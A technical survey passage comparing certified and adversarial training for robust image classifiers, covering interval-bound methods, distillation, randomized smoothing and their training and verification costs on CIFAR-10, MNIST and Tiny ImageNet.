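A verifier's success on an adversarially trained network depends heavily on the network's size. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, trained three networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and gave a leading verifier 300 seconds per image. It certified 36.7% of images for the smallest network, 1.5% for a larger one, and 0.2% for the largest, which has 17 million parameters. Accuracy under PGD attack rose with network size, from 63.00% to 73.98% and then 74.06%.

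On small networks, verifiers can prove robust accuracy very close to the upper limit set by attacks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports a verifier that proved 49.0% robust accuracy for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the upper limit was 50.0%. For a second network, it proved 54.5%, where the limit was 65.0%. The weakest verifier in the comparison proved only 38.0% for the second network, so 16.5 points of that network's apparent vulnerability were due to the weaker verifier.

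At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of Mao and colleagues' PGD network is only known to lie between about 0% and 72.41%, and that of the MTL-IBP network between 64.41% and 67.69%. The PGD network is probably more robust, since strong attacks have often given estimates close to the true robust accuracy of small networks. But nobody has shown that this holds for a seven-layer network with over ten million parameters.

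Han and Kim's smallest network allows a comparison in which both kinds of training yield proofs:

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.70% |
| IBP | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52% | 62.01% | 57.00% |

MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 20 points higher than adversarial training's, and its accuracy under attack is only one point lower. Its main disadvantage is again clean accuracy, which is 8.6 points lower.

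### The same attack on both kinds of network

Another way to avoid the verifier's limits is to ignore proofs and attack every network in the same way. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues did this in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), the first systematic comparison of certified and adversarial training. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with adversarial training and up to four certified methods, then ran an extended version of AutoAttack on all of them. If the certified networks score lower in these tests, the attacks have exposed real weaknesses in them.

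The table gives accuracy under attack for adversarial training and for a leading certified method. Fast IBP is Shi and colleagues' training method, and COAP, by Wong and Kolter, trains on the DeepZ bound.

| Task | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 97.9% | 98.3% (Fast IBP) |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 67.9% | 89.6% (Fast IBP) |
| MNIST, ℓ2 0.75 | 96.5% | 90.0% (COAP) |
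| MNIST, ℓ2 1.25 | 90.8% | 69.8% (COAP) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% (COAP) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.5% (Fast IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% (COAP) |

Adversarial training is more accurate on most tasks, and its advantage is much larger for ℓ2 balls than for ℓ∞ balls. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 72/255, two of the four certified methods had 10% accuracy, the same as always predicting one class. On Tiny ImageNet, the certified networks trailed the adversarially trained ones by up to 35 points in clean accuracy and 20 points under attack.

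MNIST with an ℓ∞ ball is the exception. Fast IBP has higher robust accuracy than adversarial training at every radius, and its lead grows from 0.4 points at a radius of 0.1 to 21.7 points at 0.4, where its clean accuracy is only 1.6 points lower. Adversarial training really does fail here, because AutoAttack found the successful attacks.

However, better adversarial training might have avoided some of it. At a radius of 0.3, De Bartolomeis and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 90.5% accuracy under attack, while Mao and colleagues got 93.83% from PGD training and 95.02% from EDAC.

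Fast IBP's narrow win on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that the two approaches perform about equally there. Fast IBP's clean accuracy was about 30 points lower.

### What widens the gap

To find out why the gap varies so much, De Bartolomeis and colleagues changed one feature of the task at a time and compared COAP with adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset in which each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, and the correct label is the sphere it lies on.

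They first changed the shape of the perturbation set, letting the attacker move an input by up to ε along only one of k fixed random directions. With more directions, one is more likely to point roughly along the shortest path to the decision boundary. The gap widened as k grew, reaching 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 points under attack on the spheres, and 15 and 5 points on CIFAR-10.

Searching a few straight lines is easy, so adversarial training could find essentially the worst case at every step of this experiment. Its advantage over COAP fits the idea that querying works well when the query returns the worst case, while COAP still relies on a loose bound.

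When they increased the radius of an ℓ2 ball, the gap grew steadily on both datasets. The pattern was less regular for ℓ∞ balls on CIFAR-10. COAP's shortfall in accuracy under attack was 4.9 points at a radius of 2/255, 10.3 at 4/255 and 7.7 at 8/255, although its shortfall in clean accuracy kept growing.

Finally, they moved the two spheres closer together, which reduces the smallest distance between inputs from different classes. The accuracy gap rose to 30 points on clean inputs and 35 under attack. They could not repeat this on CIFAR-10, because the distances between its classes are fixed.

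Their proposed explanation is the number of unstable neurons, the ReLUs that some permitted perturbation can switch on or off. These neurons cause all the error in linear relaxations such as COAP and CROWN.

For example, in the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, both ReLUs are unstable around (0, 0) at ε = 1, and CROWN's lower bound on the margin is −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5. Around (0.6, 0) at ε = 0.3, both ReLUs stay on, so the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁ and CROWN finds the exact minimum of 0.7.

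A larger radius or closer classes force the decision boundary to bend more sharply around the data. A ReLU network's boundary bends only where a ReLU switches, so more ReLUs switch close to the training inputs. This loosens the bounds, so the certified loss penalises the network for errors that no attacker could cause. In the experiments, the number of these unstable neurons rose with a larger radius, more directions and closer classes.

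This is a correlation, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed. Han and Kim come closer to a direct test. They replaced selected unstable ReLUs in an adversarially trained network with linear functions, which need no relaxation, and then continued the adversarial training.

On the middle-sized of the three CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the share of unstable neurons from 17.75% to 5.57% and raised certified accuracy from 1.5% to 46.2%. But clean accuracy fell from 86.76% to 74.31%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 73.98% to 58.33%.

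The rise in certified accuracy supports the claim that unstable neurons make robustness harder to prove. The two drops in accuracy are harder to explain as De Bartolomeis and colleagues do, because Han and Kim never trained on a loose bound. Their network lost accuracy simply because it had fewer nonlinearities. Some of the accuracy lost in certified training may therefore come from the simpler network that a proof requires, and tighter training bounds would not recover that part.

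A network with fewer unstable neurons can certify fewer images. On MNIST, Han and Kim's strongest version left 0.25% of neurons unstable and certified 81.80% of images, while a rival version with 5.05% unstable neurons certified 95.30%.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Every certified method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on the settings each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues instead look for each method's Pareto front and compare the fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of networks for which no other setting raises one kind of accuracy without lowering the other.

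Each method got three automated searches of 100 training runs, all with the same seven-layer network. The searches used fast bounds to estimate certified accuracy, and only the best candidates went through a full verifier. The table gives clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, for one point on each CIFAR-10 front. SABR is another method that combines attacks with interval bounds.

| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
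|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

Tuning improved the older methods considerably. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, CROWN-IBP had 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, so better settings added about nine points to clean accuracy and four to certified accuracy. One reason is that later users had dropped the gradual shift from clean loss to bounded loss that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018. Kaulen and colleagues found this shift important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

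The newer methods keep a clear lead at 2/255. SABR is usually better when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images and has 39.75% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 2.5 points below the accuracy under attack of Mao and colleagues' PGD network, and its clean accuracy is seven points below that network's.

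At 8/255, by contrast, all four methods contribute to the combined front and differ little. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of images at this radius in 2018, and about eight years of work have since added roughly three percentage points. Results are similar on MNIST at 0.3, where tuned IBP certifies 94.00% of images, slightly more than any newer method in Mao and colleagues' benchmark.

Changing the certified method also does little for the hardest images. Mao and colleagues found 5,206 images, out of 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, that none of their six certified networks could certify at 8/255. If the networks had failed independently, the number would have been about 766. All six networks certified 2,268 images, compared with 18 expected under independence. Some images seem to be hard for any network trained this way, perhaps because they lie close to other classes.

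Most of these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by their accuracy on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Mao and colleagues did this, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable.

They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings and keeping the test images for the final measurement. At 2/255 every front was worse than before, and at 8/255 almost every point was. Setting images aside can also leave fewer for training, which might explain part of the drop.

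Mao and colleagues tuned their adversarial baselines too, so those figures may also be inflated. But the certified methods have more settings to adjust, which makes it easier to fit them to the test set. Correcting for this tuning would more likely widen the gap between the two approaches than narrow it.

Reporting has improved in another way. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which builds a new certified method on Mao and colleagues' code, gives clean, AutoAttack and certified accuracy for each network, so readers can see both an upper bound (AutoAttack) and a lower bound (certified) on its true robust accuracy.

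### Records from different networks

The gap between the highest published accuracies is much wider than the gap in these experiments. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the certified networks above have a proven accuracy of about 35%. This 40-point difference does not measure the accuracy lost by requiring a proof.

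The record comes from a much larger network, and the training data can differ too. On Mao and colleagues' seven-layer network, the best adversarial method reaches 42.48%, only about seven points more than certified training on the same network. The other 33 or so of the 40 points are the gap between that adversarial result and the record, which also comes from adversarial training.

A defender choosing between existing models does face the full 40-point gap. But it is unknown how much of that gap would remain if someone trained a certified network of the same size on the same data. Verifiers also work best on small networks, so an experiment that fixes the network at a size suited to certification leaves out one advantage of adversarial training, that it keeps improving as networks grow.

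### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Some theorems suggest that a loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an informal version in which, for some data distributions, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but every robust classifier has to ignore those clues, which lowers its accuracy.

For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 and one strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Their average has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

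An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03, which makes this classifier wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is too large to flip, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 90% accuracy under attack. No classifier can do better under attack, because the attacker can shift the weak features until they carry no information. In this example, robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points.

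Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) object in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that such examples rely on overlapping classes. Gaussian noise can take any value, so the same input could come from either class. Robustness makes sense only if the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, and in these examples it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating stripes has the same problem, since inputs on either side of a stripe's edge have different labels however close they are.

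They instead assume that any two natural inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. Under this assumption, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, because a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest natural input. If an attacker moves a natural input x by less than ε, the altered input is still more than ε from every natural input with a different label, since those were all at least 2ε from x. The nearest natural input therefore has the right label, and the classifier is always correct, with or without an attack.

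Mangal and colleagues cite 2020 measurements showing that standard image datasets satisfy this condition. They also cite a result by Leino that extends the argument to proofs of robustness. For any data separated in this way, there is a function whose robustness a very simple check can establish exactly.

The check uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If the score has Lipschitz constant K and its distance from the decision threshold is Δ, no change smaller than Δ/K can alter the prediction. In the earlier example with the points −2, 0 and 2, the score 1 − |x| never changes faster than the input, so K = 1, and Δ = 1 at each point. The check therefore proves a radius of 1 at all three points, which is the exact value, while interval bounds could prove only 0.5 at the middle point.

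These results show that a perfect classifier exists, but a defender still has to find it. The nearest-input classifier requires every natural input, and a training set contains only a sample. De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite a proof by Raghunathan and colleagues that adversarial training on little data can raise the clean error even when the labels contain no noise. Measurements on a finite dataset also can't rule out closer pairs among uncollected images.

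Mangal and colleagues concede that a ReLU network needs more capacity to approximate Leino's function than to represent a boundary that is robust but hard to certify, and that gradient descent may not find the approximation. They also accept that training with a loose bound can over-regularise a network and so reduce its accuracy and true robustness, though they hope that better Lipschitz-based methods will lessen this effect.

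If the standard datasets are as well separated as the measurements suggest, the accuracy losses that Mao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 must come from limited training data, limited network capacity or imperfect training, rather than from overlap between classes. All three can improve. There is some evidence that capacity matters, since Kaulen and colleagues found that a wider version of the seven-layer network gave very good trade-offs between accuracy and robustness at 2/255. At 8/255, though, none of the certified methods they tuned has got far above 35%.

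## Can one defence combine attacks and bounds?

The leading certified training methods for ReLU networks all combine adversarial attacks with interval bounds. SABR and MTL-IBP, the two best methods at 2/255 in the previous section, use an attack to find a damaging input and interval bounds to keep the network simple enough for a verifier to check.

Training on attacks gives accurate networks that verifiers can rarely certify, while training on interval bounds lowers accuracy. The worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the interval loss, so a mixture of the two can be closer to it than either one alone.

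Better verifiers made such a compromise practical. When Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds in 2018, they also relied on them for most of the certification, so the bounds had to be tight. Branch and bound can now complete many proofs that interval bounds cannot, so training only has to produce a network that branch and bound can verify.

### SABR: intervals over a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compute interval bounds for only a small part of the perturbation set. Their method, SABR, handles an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x as follows:

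1. Run PGD to find an input x* in the ball with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move x* just far enough inwards that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the original ball.
4. Compute interval bounds over this small box and train on the resulting loss.

At λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes PGD training.

The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections has the margin

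m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and its lowest margin for ε = 1 is 0.5, which PGD found at (1, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, SABR moves the centre to (0.9, 0.1). In the small box, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2, so the two sums are at most 1.2 and 1.0. The interval bound on the margin is therefore 0.3, compared with −1.5 for the whole ball.

Here, a box one tenth the size makes the interval error ten times smaller, 0.2 instead of 2. The reduction can be larger in a trained network. When the ranges are very narrow, an active ReLU passes its range on unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so the average width is multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are active. Nearly every ReLU is unstable when the ranges are very wide, and the average width only halves. If the centres of the ranges follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, only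 about 2% of the neurons are active, so a ReLU layer keeps about 2% of the width of very narrow ranges but nearly 50% of the width of very wide ones.

Trained networks tend to have more inactive than active neurons. Müller and colleagues prove that when negative centres are more likely than positive ones of the same size, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width.

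### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS splits the network into earlier and later layers. It uses interval bounds to propagate the whole perturbation ball through the earlier layers, which gives a box of possible values for the neurons at the split. PGD then searches this box for the values that maximise the loss after the later layers.

The box includes combinations of values that no input produces, which raises the estimated loss. PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the estimate, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, since a certificate requires a positive margin over all of them. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 61.27% to 64.21%.

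The two-ReLU network is too shallow for TAPS to help. All of its interval error arises in the first layer, before any split, so even a perfect attack on the resulting box would return the interval bound of −1.5.

### MTL-IBP and expressive losses

MTL-IBP runs an attack and an interval calculation separately and adds their losses:

loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.

For the two-ReLU network at ε = 1, the attack's margin of 0.5 gives a logistic loss of 0.474, and the interval bound of −1.5 gives 1.701. With an interval weight of α = 0.1, the training loss is

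0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 1.701 = 0.597.

Two related methods mix the same quantities differently. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss. In the example, the mixed margin is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.554. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, giving 0.474^0.9 × 1.701^0.1 = 0.539.

De Palma and colleagues explain that all of these are expressive losses. An expressive loss has a parameter α that raises it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. SABR is also an expressive loss, with λ in the role of α.

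The best value of α, the weight on the interval loss, depends strongly on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. A small weight is enough to make the network verifiable at the smaller radius. At the larger one, the interval loss gets half the weight, which may be why the newer methods hardly improve on plain IBP there.

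Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how close each network's interval bounds came to the best possible ones. At small radii, the networks with the loosest bounds had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, they found no clear relation, and loosening the bounds could do harm.

A defender who can change the architecture can get higher certified accuracy at 8/255 than by combining attacks and intervals. SortNet, whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, about five points more than the ReLU networks. At 2/255, however, it certifies only 56.94%.

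### An unsound loss and a sound certificate

These training losses are not sound bounds, because they can fall below the worst-case loss when the attack fails. In the two-ReLU network, PGD gets stuck if it starts at (−0.5, 0.2), where both ReLUs are off, and it returns a loss of 0.079. The MTL-IBP loss is then

0.9 × 0.079 + 0.1 × 1.701 = 0.241,

about half the true worst-case loss of 0.474. SABR does worse, because its small box lies entirely in the flat region and its loss is also 0.079. MTL-IBP at least keeps an interval term that covers the whole ball.

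Some training methods deliberately depart from the true worst case. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the output range of every ReLU towards zero, so its bound may not hold even for the small box. For the same task, De Palma runs the training attack at 2.1 times the true radius, which can push the attack loss above the worst-case loss at the true radius.

None of this affects the certificate, because the verifier computes sound bounds over the full ball from the finished weights, without using the training loss or the inputs that the attack found. A poor training loss can leave a network with fewer provable predictions, but it cannot make the verifier accept a false proof. It also makes progress harder to judge during training, since a low loss no longer guarantees robustness and the defender has to run the slow verifier to check.

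### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, so a certified network might improve by imitating one. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher. In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced a method of this kind called AD-CERT. Its loss is

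(1 − α) · KL( teacher on x ‖ student on x′ ) + α · interval loss,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' class probabilities and x′ is the result of a PGD attack on the student. The student therefore has to give the same answer on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one.

Distillation replaces the hard label in MTL-IBP's attack loss with the teacher's probabilities. With a hard label, a larger logit margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the margin up. If the teacher instead gives the correct class 80% and one alternative 20%, the student's ideal margin is finite, at ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which may make the loss easier to minimise.

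The table compares each student with its teacher. Both have the same seven-layer architecture, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
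| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student loses 9.5 points of clean accuracy and four points of accuracy under attack, but it is provably robust on 65.08% of images. At 8/255, it loses almost twenty points of clean accuracy.

AD-CERT improves only slightly on MTL-IBP. At 2/255, it certifies 0.67 points more than MTL-IBP did in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. In three runs of each method at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, with a spread of ±0.90 for MTL-IBP.

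The attack is essential for passing robustness from teacher to student. In a separate test at 8/255 without the interval term, a student that matched its teacher's answers only on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.64% for a student that matched the teacher's answers on attacked images. The teacher had 42.48%.

### Copying features instead of answers

CC-DIST, which De Palma introduced earlier in 2026, trains the student to copy the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer, by adding a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, it mixes the student's value on the attacked image with the interval bounds to get a range. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther end of that range.

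Suppose a student's feature is 1 on the attacked image, its interval runs from 0 to 3, and α = 0.1. The mixed range is then 0.9 to 1.2. If the teacher's value is 1.1, the end farther from it is 0.9, and the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04.

Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised CC-IBP's average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and its certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but certified accuracy barely changed.

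CC-DIST needs a robust teacher. Replacing it with an ordinarily trained one lowered certified accuracy at 2/255 from 64.60% to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP, which uses no teacher. But a more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On Tiny ImageNet, a teacher with a different and stronger architecture produced a worse student than a teacher with the student's own architecture.

De Palma also ran a verifier on the first 500 test images for each teacher. On CIFAR-10, it certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255, which supports the near-zero figures that Mao and colleagues inferred from ten time-outs. But on Tiny ImageNet, where Mao and colleagues had also reported roughly zero, it certified 17.4% for the teacher, compared with 32.6% for the student.

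Each of the two distillation methods has done better in its inventors' own experiments. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* trained both with the same teacher and the same settings, which came from tuning AD-CERT. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-DIST certified 59.80%. De Palma's own version of CC-DIST certified 64.60%.

De Palma found that, at the same radius, copying class scores certified 63.65%, about one percentage point less than copying features. That test applied the teacher's scores to a mixture of attack and interval margins, whereas AD-CERT doesn't apply the teacher to the intervals, so the result doesn't settle the question either.

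Comparing each method at its inventors' settings is fairer. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is then about half a point higher, while CC-DIST's clean accuracy is 2.3 points higher. Most defenders would probably prefer CC-DIST's result.

### Using interval bounds to resist attacks

The combination can also help a defender who doesn't need proofs. De Palma and colleagues tuned interval-based losses for accuracy under attack and tested whether they prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur when a model is trained on single-step attacks.

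Attacks and bounds should plausibly work together, because narrow intervals leave fewer ReLUs that can switch, so the loss surface has fewer bends that could send a single-step attack in the wrong direction. De Palma and colleagues found that training with more attack steps lowers a network's interval loss, even though the training never uses intervals.

They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data, using plain FGSM as the attack. Without intervals, accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to nearly zero halfway through training at a radius of 8/255, and by the third pass at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both radii. ForwAbs is a penalty that needs less computation than the other two because it multiplies the input widths through the absolute values of each layer's weights and ignores the ReLUs.

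They then used N-FGSM, a stronger single-step method that adds more random noise before the step. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM alone still collapsed at large radii, but each of the three additions prevented this. At 24/255, the combined methods also had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than five-step PGD training, and took less computing time. But with the same settings at 12/255, they did much worse than N-FGSM alone. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding MTL-IBP at 12/255 caused a collapse that did not occur with N-FGSM alone.

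Interval bounds did better on shallower networks. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs for the seven-layer network, trained for 160 passes with a gradually rising radius. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure IBP | 29.43 ± 0.96% | 21.72 ± 0.68% | 16.73 ± 0.43% | 3.78 ± 0.16% |
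| Ten-step PGD | 40.14 ± 0.65% | 21.13 ± 0.60% | 15.14 ± 0.46% | 6.15 ± 0.16% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.32 ± 0.71% | 18.19 ± 0.32% | 11.47 ± 0.29% | 5.52 ± 0.18% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76 ± 0.30% | 7.13 ± 11.43% | 0.23 ± 0.64% | 0.02 ± 0.06% |

Pure IBP, which never runs an attack, beats ten-step PGD training at 24/255 on CIFAR-10. Its average is also higher at 16/255, but the confidence intervals overlap. For the IBP networks at 24/255, interval bounds alone certify 16.56% of images, almost as many as survive AutoAttack.

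This advantage is narrow. At 8/255, pure IBP is almost eleven points behind ten-step PGD, and it also loses on CIFAR-100. Even at 24/255, where it wins, its accuracy is low, since a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10%. The table omits newer adversarial methods such as EDAC, which might have done better than standard PGD training.

Depth is another obstacle. Before training, the 18-layer network's interval loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower ones, and pure IBP could not train it with the usual short schedule. MTL-IBP also had difficulty, because in a weighted sum such a huge interval loss either has almost no influence or overwhelms the attack loss. Exp-IBP works better because it in effect averages the logarithms of the two losses.

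### Attacking a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing can also use attacks in training. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman and colleagues (2019) trained the base classifier on inputs chosen to fool the smoothed classifier's vote.

A vote changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Salman and colleagues therefore replaced each noisy copy's vote with the base classifier's probability for the correct class, p_y, and attacked the average:

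loss = −ln( average over noise η of p_y(x′ + η) ).

Each training round draws a few noise samples and keeps them fixed while PGD searches an ℓ2 ball for the x′ with the highest loss. The base classifier then trains on x′ with the same noise added.

Taking the average inside the logarithm directs the attack at the vote as a whole. Suppose the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. An attack that lowers the second probability to 0.001 nearly triples the average of the two separate losses, from 1.20 to 3.51. But the average probability only falls from 0.50 to 0.45, so the attack does little to change the outcome.

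The certificate needs no adjustment, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% with Cohen and colleagues' training on random noise to 58% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. On ImageNet it rose from 49% to 56% at 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at 3.0. Each figure is for the best of many trained models at that radius.

The later paper *MACER* (Zhai et al., 2020) dropped the attack and trained the base classifier to increase the certified radius directly. This is possible because the radius formula is differentiable when it uses probabilities instead of votes.

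Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoisers, which need no robust training, certified more CIFAR-10 images than Salman and colleagues' method at a radius of 0.5 but fewer at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues reintroduced a form of adversarial training by fine-tuning on hard noise, and their method certified more images than Salman and colleagues' at both radii.

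## How much computation does each defence need?

Adversarial training requires extra computation only while the network is being trained. Certified training of a ReLU network can require less computation than adversarial training, but verifying the finished network may take longer than training it. Randomized smoothing requires most of its computation at prediction time, when it classifies thousands of noisy copies of each input.

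### Training

Let T be the cost of one ordinary training step, which runs a batch of images forwards through the network and then backwards to get the gradient. Mao and colleagues express the cost of each method in this unit, with M as the number of attack steps, counting every restart:

- **PGD training** costs (M + 1)T, for M attack steps and one weight update.
- **IBP training** costs 2T, because it carries two bounds through the network instead of one value.
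- **CROWN-IBP** costs 4T in its most efficient form.
- **SABR and MTL-IBP** cost (M + 2)T, for an attack and an interval calculation.

Training with the seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues therefore takes 8T per batch, while single-step adversarial training and IBP each take 2T. Total computation also depends on the number of passes through the data. Mądry and colleagues' 205 passes take as much computation as 1,640 passes of ordinary training. Shi and colleagues' 160-pass recipe for IBP takes as much as 320 ordinary passes, but earlier IBP recipes with 2,000 passes take as much as 4,000.

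Mao and colleagues also measured how many hours each method took on CIFAR-10 with a single GPU. They used a different GPU for each radius, so the hours can only be compared between methods at the same radius.

| Method | Training, 2/255 | Verification, 2/255 | Training, 8/255 | Verification, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.8 | – | 17.8 | – |
| EDAC | 36 | – | 36 | – |
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
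| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 53 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 44 | 11.4 | 18 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 | 6.1 | 16 |

At 8/255, PGD training took about six times as long as IBP training. By the formulas, it should have taken 15.5 times as long, since it used ten steps and three restarts (M = 30). One likely reason for the difference is that an attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so it takes less computation than a full training step. IBP training also has overheads that the formula omits, such as Shi and colleagues' penalties.

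At 8/255, MTL-IBP took a third as long as PGD training, although both run an attack. Mao and colleagues used one attack step per restart for MTL-IBP at 8/255 because more steps lowered its certified accuracy. At 2/255, they used eight steps, and MTL-IBP took longer than PGD training.

A defender rarely gets good results from the first training run. Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, searching for good MTL-IBP settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,577 hours on Tiny ImageNet. The searches for plain IBP took 96 hours on CIFAR-10 and 758 hours on Tiny ImageNet.

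For randomized smoothing, training the base classifier on noisy images takes T per batch, like ordinary training. Salman and colleagues' adversarial version takes about 44T with four noisy copies of each image and ten attack steps, because every step has to process all the copies.

### Verification after training

Verification took longer than training for almost every certified network in the table, and Kaulen and colleagues report even larger totals. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, they needed 1,311 hours to verify ten MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours to verify eleven SABR networks, all on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. These are the networks on the two trade-off curves. Verification averaged about 131 hours per MTL-IBP network and 144 hours per SABR network on one H100, or roughly 50 seconds per test image.

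A few images can account for most of that time. The average for MTL-IBP was 47 seconds, so at most 4.7% of the images can have used the full 1,000 seconds.

Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the totals six- to sevenfold, to 208 and 227 hours. The trade-off curves stayed essentially the same, although the longer limit certified slightly more images. A defender can therefore use the short limit to compare settings and the long one only for the network that will be deployed. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

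Verification time depends strongly on how the network was trained. Plain IBP networks took only 7 seconds per image to verify at 2/255, because fast bounds settled most cases without branch and bound. MTL-IBP networks took 12 seconds per image at 8/255, where training puts more weight on the interval bounds.

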